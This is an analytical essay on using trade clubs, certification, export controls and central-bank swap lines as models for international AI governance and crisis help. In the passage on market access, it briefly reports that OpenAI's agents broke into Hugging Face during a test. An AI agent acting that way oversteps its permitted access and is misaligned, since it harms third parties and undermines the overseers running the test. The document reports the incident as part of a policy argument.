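Governments left penalties out of the Paris Agreement so that countries would join. The opposite approach is to make staying out expensive. Economists call a group of countries a club if it gives its members benefits, or imposes costs on outsiders, to get others to join. Members usually trade freely with one another and restrict trade with everyone else.

In the example of the ten countries that share an atmosphere, cutting emissions costs a country 4.5 and brings each of the ten a benefit of 1. Only five of them sign a treaty in Barrett's model. Suppose each member also restricts trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5.

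| Members so far | Next country gets, if it stays out | Next country gets, if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A club of five countries doesn't grow, because a sixth would still do better outside. But once eight of the ten countries are in, the other two want to join and no member wants to leave. The restrictions have turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on whether the club gets past seven members. If each member's restrictions instead reduced an outsider's payoff by 0.8, a sixth country would join the club of five, and the rest would follow.

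The table leaves out the harm that restrictions do to the members, who lose a supplier or a customer. If that loss hurts them more than the outsider's absence from the agreement does, the outsider can reasonably expect them to drop the restrictions.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 initially required its members to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals found in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by 1999. It could take effect only once at least eleven governments, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so its membership was large from the start. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members as of 1 January 1990. The original wording, as UNEP gives it, also required members to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members.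 A chemical company therefore gained little by moving its plant to a country outside the treaty. A non-member could escape the ban by submitting data showing that it kept to the limits, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct as well as its membership.

The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible, because customs officers can't tell how a circuit board was cleaned by inspecting it.

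The trade ban was one of several incentives to join. China and India stayed out at first because they didn't want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Poorer countries also got ten more years to comply. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* lists technical advice and open trade among the other benefits of membership. Substitutes also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

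Every country eventually joined, so the members never had to keep up the ban against a major economy. The threat of the ban may have persuaded countries to join, but they might also have joined without it.

The treaty has an unusual rule for tightening limits, set out in the amended text in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000). Members try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every member about six months later, without ratification. Members used this rule in 1990 to turn the 50% cut into a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as International Trade Centre's *Protocol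 to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains. Trade seems to help here too, as *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found an association between trade liberalisation and faster ratification of the amendments.

An AI treaty could use the same division, letting parties lower an existing threshold by vote but requiring ratification for a new kind of duty. This would be much faster than negotiating a protocol each time. But the United States and China would have to accept limits on their developers that they might have voted against, and neither has shown any sign of wanting that.

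### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for carbon dioxide in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would all adopt a minimum carbon price and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. To test the idea, he modelled the world as 15 regions, each deciding whether it would be better off as a member. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%.

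| Carbon price members must adopt | Participation |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No stable club that does more than a minimum |
| $12.50 or $25 | Full, with tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | Enough for over 90% of the efficient cut in emissions, with tariffs of about 5% or more |
| $100 | Well short of full, even at 10% |

Small tariffs strongly encourage participation in this model because trade is worth a great deal to most regions and a modest carbon price costs them little. At $100 a tonne, however, joining costs more than the tariff does. Tariffs therefore make the trade-off between ambition and participation much less severe, but they don't remove it.

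Nordhaus assumed that outsiders don't retaliate, and ruling out retaliation would require changes to world trade law. In practice, large economies often answer a tariff with one of their own. His tariff also gives club members some gain at outsiders' expense, which makes the threat easier to believe but gives outsiders a reason to call it protectionism.

### Europe's carbon border charge

No government has adopted Nordhaus's flat tariff. The European Union instead charges importers for the carbon emitted in producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023 and have owed payment since January 2026, though the charge starts small and will not reach its full rate until 2034.

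Suppose a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions, and the carbon price per tonne is €75 in the EU and €15 in the exporting country. At the full rate, the importer would owe 2 × (75 − 15) = €120. If the exporting country raised its own price to €75, the charge would disappear and the whole €150 would go to its own treasury. The prospect of keeping that revenue may persuade its finance minister more than an appeal about the climate would.

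Some governments have moved in this direction. Türkiye, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year. Both also had other reasons, and China's carbon price is far below Europe's. India has objected to the charge for years, and Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization. The United States, which has no national carbon price, complained, and in August 2025 the EU promised to look for "additional flexibilities" for American exporters.

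Nordhaus thought this type of charge was too weak to bring countries into a club, because most emissions come from things that aren't traded across borders, such as domestic electricity. Early experience fits his view fairly well. The charge influences countries that sell the covered goods to Europe and have no other way to pressure Europe.

### How banks enforce the rules on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing without a treaty. The political scientist Robert Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, traces it to a short paragraph in the declaration of the 1989 G7 summit, which the leaders of France and the United States supported. The FATF began with 16 members and now has 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

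Reviewers for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assess whether a country's laws meet 40 recommendations and whether its authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting launderers. They don't inspect banks. A country that does badly gets time to improve, and may then go on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan for getting off it. The worst cases go on a black list, which in 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

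FATF asks its members to apply extra scrutiny to dealings with blacklisted countries. Banks go much further, because one bad customer can lead to billions in fines and the loss of the partner banks they need to clear dollars. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion, partly for letting Mexican drug cartels launder money. Many banks would rather drop a risky country than vet each customer there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Nobody has to persuade governments to punish a listed country, because banks do it to protect themselves. This also hurts honest people, including migrants who can no longer send money home cheaply.

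Trager considers FATF highly effective at changing what states do. This is true of legislation, but FATF's effect on crime is less clear. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of laundered money. An AI body built the same way might likewise get states to pass good laws long before anyone knew whether models had become safer.

FATF has put G20 members such as Türkiye and South Africa on its grey list, but never the United States or China. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for knowing who owns its companies, yet FATF didn't list it. Members suspended Russia in 2023 but didn't blacklist it, although Ukraine asked them to.

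### Which treaties achieve their aims

Case studies tend to focus on successes, so it helps to look at many treaties together. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average.

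Outside trade and finance, Hoffman and colleagues compared four features that negotiators can include in a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that a treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They also report that treaties negotiated in economic organisations had measurable effects while those from UN agencies did not, and that treaties seemed less effective when more countries negotiated them.

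This is bad news for AI agreements that rely on reporting alone. But the evidence on enforcement is weaker than the advice based on it suggests. Governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they already mean to keep, so part of the apparent effect of enforcement may come from their willingness to comply. An average also hides exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects when studies measured from the date of signing than from the date a treaty became law. They take this to suggest that negotiation itself changes behaviour, which would be odd if penalties were the main cause of the change.

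### A plan to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how a club for AI might operate. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. To be certified, a country would write the common minimum standards into its own law and show that its regulators can enforce them.

The standards might require three types of licence. Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. AI companies would need a licence based on their security and record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed customers.

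Two trade rules would then make the certificate valuable:

- Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
- Members would refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to adopt both rules before they can be certified. Punishing an outsider usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Their proposal would make restriction the default, so avoiding it would take effort. They acknowledge that if a key market left, others might drop their restrictions too, and the whole arrangement could collapse.

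Governments with leading developers have a particular reason to like the certification plan, because only domestic regulators would enter the laboratories. Foreign inspectors might steal secrets, or those governments might suspect them of it.

The export rule is workable, since advanced chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. The import rule looks much harder to apply. A car whose designers used an uncertified model looks like any other car, so customs officers would face the same problem that the ozone treaty's members gave up on in 1993. A narrower rule, covering AI services and models but not everything made with their help, would be easier to apply but would put less pressure on outsiders.

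### Trager's standards body

In a December 2026 article, Trager returns to the idea, using FATF as the main model. A summit or a meeting of ministers would found the body by declaration. Its members would adopt standards that might forbid deploying models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. The standards might also require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision that can stop the process. Members could revise the standards quickly. Trager points out that FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

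Laws are public, so the body could check without an on-site inspection whether the United States requires developers to report incidents. Members would trade chips, cloud services and the most capable models only with countries that meet the standards. Compliant countries would get access to advanced models and computing power, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article.

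Companies that rent out computing power would play the part of the banks. They would look for suspicious activity in their systems and report it, and since every member would require the same, none of them would lose customers to a laxer rival elsewhere. The analogy is weaker here than Trager makes it sound. A bank that reports a launderer loses one customer, but the largest cloud companies would be reporting on themselves or on their most important partners. Of the three largest, Google is itself a frontier developer, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Banks also report because regulators have fined some of them enormous sums, and no cloud company has faced comparable fines over AI.

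Trager acknowledges that his proposed body couldn't verify compliance as thoroughly as nuclear inspectors do, or catch a secret state programme without chip tracking and site visits. His case for it, which is fair, is that governments could set it up within months and strengthen it later. Like the pact proposed by Wagman, a former chair of FATF's group on risk, it depends on heavy penalties for cheating, and the difficulty is finding someone who can impose them.

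### Who could exclude the United States or China?

The successful clubs had powerful founders. The United States and the European Community made most of the world's CFCs, and FATF's founders controlled the main financial centres and the dollar. Other countries then had to choose whether to join clubs they depended on.

The United States and China hold most of the world's computing capacity, and the European Union has only about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Trager therefore wants Washington and Beijing to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, while still being bound by the rules. He expects them to join, especially if their trading partners do, because membership would make it easier to sell their technology abroad. Getting them to join would probably require consensus, which would also let either of them block its own listing.

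Trager thinks the body is worth founding even without the United States and China. It would reduce the risk from other countries, and American and Chinese companies would have to follow its rules to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

That fallback has a problem if the body certifies countries, because an American developer can't comply on its own. It might accept every test the body requires and still lose access because Washington had declined to pass the necessary law. The members would have to either certify companies from uncertified countries, which gives up the original plan's main simplification, or shut out the best models available. FATF would have faced a similar difficulty in 1989 if the United States had stayed outside and the other members had tried to cut it off from the dollar.

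China is a different case because the United States already denies it many advanced chips, so a threat to withhold them won't persuade it to join a club. An offer to restore supply in return for compliance might, but only the United States can make that offer credibly.

### What smaller states could withhold

The chip supply chain is the strongest argument for Trager's position. American companies design the leading AI chips, but they need machines, memory and materials from a few allies to make them.

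| Country | What it could withhold | What limits the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits | Existing factories and chips keep working, and the machines contain American parts |
| Germany | Optical equipment | It is mainly useful in combination with the Dutch machines |
| South Korea | Memory | Chips are among its largest exports, and it relies on American troops |
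| Japan | Chipmaking materials | It relies on American defence too |
| Taiwan | Chipmaking materials, and most of the finished chips | It buys its weapons from the United States |

A memory shortage would slow American developers within months, whereas a ban on new lithography machines would take years to have much effect. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment could do real harm if they all acted together, but any one of them acting alone would mostly hurt its own industry. Several would also be risking their security for the sake of AI standards. Taiwan, for example, seems very unlikely to cut off the United States, which it expects to help defend it.

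The Dutch government is the most likely to try restricting trade with outsiders. It backs international oversight of frontier AI and published the September appeal for it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has also been resisting American pressure over chips. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2026, would push allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment to designated Chinese plants. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but its account relies mostly on Reuters.

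The Dutch government under Jetten wants to decide its own export policy, which is a much smaller step than using exports against Washington. Export leverage seems better suited to bargaining inside a club, where the Netherlands or South Korea could make their cooperation conditional on a stricter standard.

### American chip controls: a working tool or a spent one?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which gives some evidence of what such restrictions do. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, says the last two presidents were fairly successful at keeping the best chips from China. It cites a Reuters report that renewed controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. So the restrictions do work, in the sense that they make AI development slower and more expensive for their target.

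A club's members must keep trade restrictions in place while an outsider refuses the rules and lift them once it accepts. The United States has done neither. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts that Trump dropped a ban in 2025 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied him. That December he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee on sales, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2026 his administration tightened the rules again. Safety had little to do with any of these decisions. Chinese officials can see that they might get chips by paying or waiting, but they have no reason to think that regulating their developers well would get them any.

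The rule of November 2026 closes a gap that had let Chinese companies use American chips in data centres abroad. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. To comply, exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are. A club on Trager's model would need the same information, so it could use the procedures developed for the American controls.

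The restrictions are also making potential members resentful. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Singapore has been asking for mandatory testing and a framework convention, but its support for AI safety has not guaranteed it a supply of chips.

Restrictions also become less effective the longer they last, because China builds more of its own chip industry and a future threat to cut it off will matter less. The Hindustan Times column argues that access to chips abroad had been useful because it drew Chinese demand away from Chinese chipmakers. If so, the November rule gains time now but reduces leverage later. Ozone diplomats didn't face this problem, since they wanted countries to develop their own substitutes for CFCs.

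The US government has also used export controls against an American company. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality and switched the models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The case shows that governments can enforce a ban on access to a hosted model within a day. It also showed foreign customers that they have little say in such decisions.

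### Market access in return for safety tests

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that smaller countries could carry out through their own laws. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others would open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. These countries would share testing facilities and agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

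The plan avoids the flaw in Trager's fallback, because a company can meet the condition whatever its government thinks. And because developers usually sell one model everywhere, a test that Brazil and Japan require would protect Americans too.

How much such a club could demand depends on what the market is worth. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, of which 30 comes from the club's members, and that testing costs it 3 in fees and delays. It will accept the tests. If the members instead ask it to halt a training run while its rivals carry on, and this would cost it 50, it will give up the 30 and leave. Market access can therefore buy testing and incident reports much more easily than a slower race. (The numbers are invented, but a developer that believes it is close to superintelligence would put the second figure far higher.)

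Companies have left markets over less restrictive rules. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. If many developers did the same, the members would lose tools that their businesses rely on, and voters would notice. The members could turn to other suppliers, but the alternatives to American models are mostly Chinese, and those would have to pass the same tests.

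Models that anyone can download are harder to keep out. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* suggests that the United States bar GitHub, Hugging Face and cloud providers from hosting a foreign model until it passes American safety tests. This would stop most businesses from using an uncertified model, but probably not a determined criminal, who would need to obtain only one copy.

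A more serious gap is that a developer can do harm before it has anything to sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the other incidents that Biometric Update describes also happened before the models reached customers. A rule applied at the point of sale doesn't cover them. Members could extend the condition to how a company trains and tests its models internally, but that would mean asking for audits inside American laboratories, which the White House might forbid.

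British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays Politico. An official told Politico that the approach would resemble a coalition of the willing, yet the pact needs American and Chinese approval. If either country refuses, the others could still require tests in their own markets. They would have to act together, because a developer can give up the Brazilian or Japanese market far more easily than thirty markets at once.

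## Emergency help: central-bank lending and AI incidents

Treaties and clubs have to get countries to do something they would rather leave to others. In a financial panic, however, a country able to help may gain by doing so even if nobody promises anything in return. That makes emergency lending an attractive model for AI incidents, in which governments would have no time to negotiate.

### Why European banks ran short of dollars

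A European bank needs dollars to buy American mortgage securities. American banks get many of their dollars from depositors, but European banks had few dollar depositors. They instead borrowed dollars from other banks and from investors, often for short periods, and renewed the loans as they fell due. *Federal Reserve Financial Crisis Response* cites an estimate that Dutch, German, Swiss and British banks had a dollar funding gap of about $1 trillion by mid-2007.

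On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value the funds' assets. *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge 2010) describes how banks began to doubt one another and almost stopped lending to each other for longer than overnight. Many banks had also promised backup funding to investment vehicles that they kept off their books. When investors stopped buying the vehicles' short-term debt, the banks needed more dollars just as lenders became unwilling to provide them.

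The shortage soon reached New York. European banks rushed to borrow there each morning and pushed up the overnight interest rate, which then fell sharply after European markets closed. The Federal Reserve uses that rate as its main policy tool, so these swings reduced its control over policy. Foreign banks were also selling mortgages and other assets to raise cash, which added to the pressure on American markets.

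The European Central Bank (ECB) can create euros but not dollars. It could have sold its reserves, but the euro area's central banks held only about $200 billion in foreign currency, and the ECB eventually borrowed more than $310 billion. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, pointed out in a 2009 policy meeting that foreign central banks only move existing dollars around when they sell reserves, whereas the Federal Reserve can add new ones.

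### One swap from start to finish

Suppose the ECB draws $10 billion for 90 days, when a euro is worth $1.25.

1. The Federal Reserve credits the ECB with $10 billion, and the ECB credits the Federal Reserve with €8 billion. They agree to reverse the exchange in 90 days at the same rate.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area and takes securities from them as collateral.
3. After 90 days the banks repay the ECB. It returns the $10 billion with interest and gets its €8 billion back.

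In 2008 the interest rate was typically one percentage point above the rate that markets expected for overnight loans. If the expected rate was 2%, the ECB would owe 3% a year, or $75 million for the 90 days. The Federal Reserve pays no interest on the euros and leaves them at the ECB.

Neither side's obligation changes if the euro falls to $1.10 in the meantime. If one of the borrowing banks fails, the ECB sells the collateral and bears any remaining loss. The Federal Reserve would lose money only if the ECB itself defaulted, and it would then still hold €8 billion. All transactions under the 2007–2010 lines were completed on the agreed terms, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*.

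American officials also considered lending directly to foreign banks, but they would have had to assess banks they hardly knew and collateral they knew even less about. Under a swap, the foreign central bank, which is best placed to make those judgements, makes them and covers any losses if they are wrong.

### From $24 billion to no limit

| Date | What the Federal Reserve did |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | Announced lines of $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for Switzerland |
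| By mid-September 2008 | Raised them to $55 billion and $12 billion |
| 18 September | Added Japan, Britain and Canada |
| 24 September | Added Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark |
| 29 September | Raised the combined limit to $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | Removed the limits for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan |
| 28–29 October | Added New Zealand, then Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore |

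The rush in September followed the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on the 15th. On 8 October six central banks, including the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England, also cut interest rates together, most of them by half a percentage point. The ECB had raised its rate three months earlier out of concern about inflation, but by October each of the six had its own reasons to cut and could have done so alone, so the joint announcement mostly added reassurance. The uncapped swap lines a week later provided dollars to banks that nobody would lend to, which the rate cuts had not done.

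Lending under the lines peaked at more than $580 billion in the week ending 10 December 2008, over a quarter of the Federal Reserve's total assets. More than half of it went to the ECB. Borrowing then fell quickly because the dollars cost more than they would in a normal market. The Federal Reserve closed the lines in February 2010, reopened some three months later when Europe's debt crisis worsened, and made five permanent in 2013.

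When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, the Federal Reserve extended swap lines to nine more countries. On 24 March Japanese banks borrowed $89 billion, compared with the Bank of Japan's one-day lending record of $50 billion during the 2008 crisis. Lending peaked lower in 2020 than in 2008 but grew about as fast over two months, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*.

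### Why it could act so quickly

*The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) is an insiders' account of these decisions. In October 2008 the governor of Mexico's central bank, Guillermo Ortiz, approached Federal Reserve officials at the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Several large Mexican companies had bet against the dollar and were losing heavily. By the end of the month, Mexico had a $30 billion swap line.

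No legislature had to vote on the lending. The Federal Reserve already had the legal power to do it under the section of its founding act that covers ordinary market operations. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* notes that the Fed did not need its emergency powers for the 2020 lines either. Lending the dollars through the IMF instead, as some economists suggested, would have required explicit approval from Congress.

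A single committee had the authority to decide, and it approved the first swap line on a conference call. Its members met regularly with their foreign counterparts, and central banks had used swaps since the 1960s, though mostly to manage exchange rates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve had opened swap lines for thirty days to keep markets working. The Federal Reserve could also correct a mistake easily, because the loans lasted three months at most and it could refuse new ones.

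The Federal Reserve was mainly protecting American markets. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, told the Fed's policy committee that issuing the world's reserve currency created no obligation to others, but that "we have an interest in helping these guys".

Even so, the first swap line came four months after the trouble began. Sheets et al. estimate that the amounts approved in December 2007 were at least ten times too small. In the ECB's auctions in summer 2008, European banks asked for far more dollars than the ECB could supply. The ECB had at first been reluctant to look like a borrower, and presented itself as helping the Federal Reserve with an American problem. A government may be at least as concerned about appearances if its AI developer has just caused an accident abroad or its hospitals have just been hacked.

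### Who got a line and who didn't

A lender of last resort lends in a panic when nobody else will, so its refusal is serious. The Federal Reserve had long experience with the rich countries that received its swap lines. The four emerging economies were new, and the Fed's staff gave three reasons for choosing them: they mattered to the world economy or its financial markets, they had run sensible policies and were suffering from other countries' mistakes, and a swap line would probably help.

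Ben Bernanke, the chairman, consulted the secretaries of the Treasury and of state. He reported that both thought these four were the right choice, on diplomatic as well as economic grounds, and that there probably shouldn't be more. The Federal Reserve turned down Iceland, whose three largest banks collapsed that month. Chile, Indonesia, Peru and the Dominican Republic also asked without success, according to the economist Eswar Prasad, whom Sheets and colleagues cite. Some other applicants' names are still redacted in the published transcript.

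Need alone was therefore not enough to get a swap line. Iceland was desperate but too small for its troubles to do much damage in New York. Brazil and Singapore got lines they never used. South Korea's borrowing peaked at about $16 billion, and Mexico drew once, for $3.2 billion. Donald Kohn, then the Federal Reserve's vice-chairman, later said that judging other countries' policies and banks had been uncomfortable.

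Countries without a swap line could go to the IMF, which hurriedly created a fast loan for well-run economies. No country used it, partly because asking the IMF for money looked like an admission of weakness. Other central banks have since built their own networks of swap lines. By 2020 there were around 170 lines, many of them with China's central bank.

### Did the lines work?

Demand for dollars fell in 2009, which is consistent with the lending having worked, but demand would also have fallen if markets had recovered for other reasons. Fleming and Klagge compared what foreign and American banks reported paying for three-month dollar loans. The gap was close to zero before the crisis and reached record levels after Lehman failed. Announcing unlimited lines had little visible effect on the gap. It began to narrow in early November 2008, once central banks were lending much larger amounts.

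In *Central Bank Swap Lines*, Bahaj and Reis (2021) study the Federal Reserve's November 2011 cut in the charge on its swap lines, from 1 percentage point above the expected overnight rate to half a point. They chose this smaller change over the panic of 2007–2009 because too much happened at once during the panic for anyone to isolate the effect of the lines.

A European bank can borrow dollars directly, or it can borrow euros, exchange them for dollars and fix in advance the price at which it will change them back. Both routes should cost about the same. When dollars are scarce, the indirect route costs more, and the swap line should limit how much more:

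extra cost ≤ (swap-line rate − dollar market rate) + (ECB policy rate − ECB deposit rate)

If the indirect route cost more than this, a bank could take dollars from the swap line, exchange them for euros, deposit the euros at the ECB and lock in a profit. The second bracket accounts for the deposit paying less than the policy rate. If that difference is 0.25 percentage points, the 2011 cut should have lowered the ceiling from 1.25 points to 0.75.

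Bahaj and Reis found what the formula predicts. After the cut, the extra cost fell for currencies whose central banks had a line, compared with similar currencies without one, and the highest quotes fell too. Their second test relied on the lines opening only once a week. From 2016 the extra cost tended to jump at the end of each quarter, and it fell sharply on the day the last swap operation before quarter-end settled. Banks with access to a line also bought more dollar bonds from companies after the cut, and the prices of those bonds rose. The evidence that the banks' own shares gained is weaker.

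This is good evidence that cheaper emergency dollars ease a shortage. It can't tell us how bad 2008 would have been without them.

### A promise the lender can withdraw

Although the five swap lines are called permanent, either the Federal Reserve or its partner can end the arrangement or refuse any single request, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions*. For years this seemed a formality. Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines* reports that some foreign officials now worry the Federal Reserve might not provide dollars in the next crisis. In August 2025, Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* discussed how foreign central banks might protect themselves against losing access.

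It also warned that ending the lines could destabilise American markets and weaken the dollar's global role. The Federal Reserve therefore has the same reason to lend as it had in 2008. But the worry is that an American government might not let it act on that reason, and evidence from 2008 or 2020 cannot settle whether one would.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Foreign users of American AI experienced a supply cutoff in June 2026, when the export order against foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut off everyone's access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days.

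Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the Anthropic shutdown with the financial crisis of 2008, when he was governor of the Bank of Canada. He called it "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models", according to Stan (2026) in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He was worried about systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads until a whole system stops working, because so many users depend on the same few models. He didn't blame any one company.

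Carney's comparison is right about dependence. European banks had built a large business on borrowed dollars, and by 2026 companies in many countries had built theirs on a few American models. But in 2008 a public institution stepped in when private lenders became afraid to lend, whereas in 2026 the public institution caused the shortage. A closer financial parallel would be the Federal Reserve cancelling the swap lines when markets were calm.

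There was also no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Only Anthropic could supply those models, much as only the Federal Reserve can supply dollars, and the American government had told Anthropic to stop supplying them. Users could switch to another developer's model more easily than they could find another world currency, but most models of similar quality were also American and subject to the same controls.

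The ban also hurt Americans, because Anthropic could not check nationality. That harm may help explain why the ban was short. If the company learns to check, a future government could cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans' work, and it would have less reason to relent. In banking, by contrast, the damage spreads back to the United States through markets that officials cannot easily isolate.

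### Lending a defensive model

Outsiders would miss such a model most in cyber defence. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that month in *Agents of change* (2026) that models' skill at finding software vulnerabilities had surprised central banks in the spring. The same model that helps a bank repair its systems can help a thief break into them.

Suppose one of these models finds a serious flaw in payment software that banks use worldwide. American banks trade with foreign ones every day, so a successful attack in Frankfurt or Seoul could be expensive in New York within hours. The United States would then have much the same reason to help as it had in 2008.

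The American government could follow the Federal Reserve's division of labour by giving a foreign AI safety institute access to an AI model. The institute would choose the banks and hospitals that needed the model, monitor how they used it and cut off anyone who misused it. Officials could write the agreement and approve the export licences before an attack. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends preparing this general kind of crisis agreement in advance.

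The foreign institute could not take over the risk as the ECB does, though. The ECB covers the loss if a bank in Frankfurt fails to repay, but if somebody in Frankfurt used the model to attack an American hospital, the hospital would bear the loss, and the German institute could not undo the harm by giving something back.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Say that opening the model costs the United States 1 and saves it an expected 6 by keeping an attack from spreading. This is as good a bargain as the dollar loan in the earlier example, with a net gain of 5. But suppose there is also a chance p that the model's abilities end up with an attacker, at a cost of 50. Helping then pays only if

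6 − 1 − 50p > 0, or p < 0.1.

(The numbers are invented.) For a close ally with good security, p may be well below 10%. For a country with weak security it may not be, and the American government would probably assume that it was not for China. Many of the institutions that most need help would therefore be the least likely to get it. Iceland was in the same position, but because it was too small to matter to New York. A small, badly defended country does matter in a cyber emergency, because attackers can use its computers as a base.

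Dollars also do less damage if misused. The Federal Reserve could create as many as foreign banks wanted and withdraw them when the panic ended. AI has no equally harmless form of emergency help. Each new user of a model that finds security flaws is another possible attacker, and a provider can end access but can't take back what the user has learned.

### Sharing fixes

The closest equivalent to emergency dollar lending in AI is a software patch. It costs almost nothing to copy, doesn't run out, and gives nobody a new general capability. But a skilled attacker can compare the patched program with the old version and find the flaw, so once some countries have the patch, those without it are in more danger than before. A lender can reasonably start with its most important partners and add others later, as the Federal Reserve did over ten months, but whoever distributes a patch should try to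 reach everyone at almost the same time.

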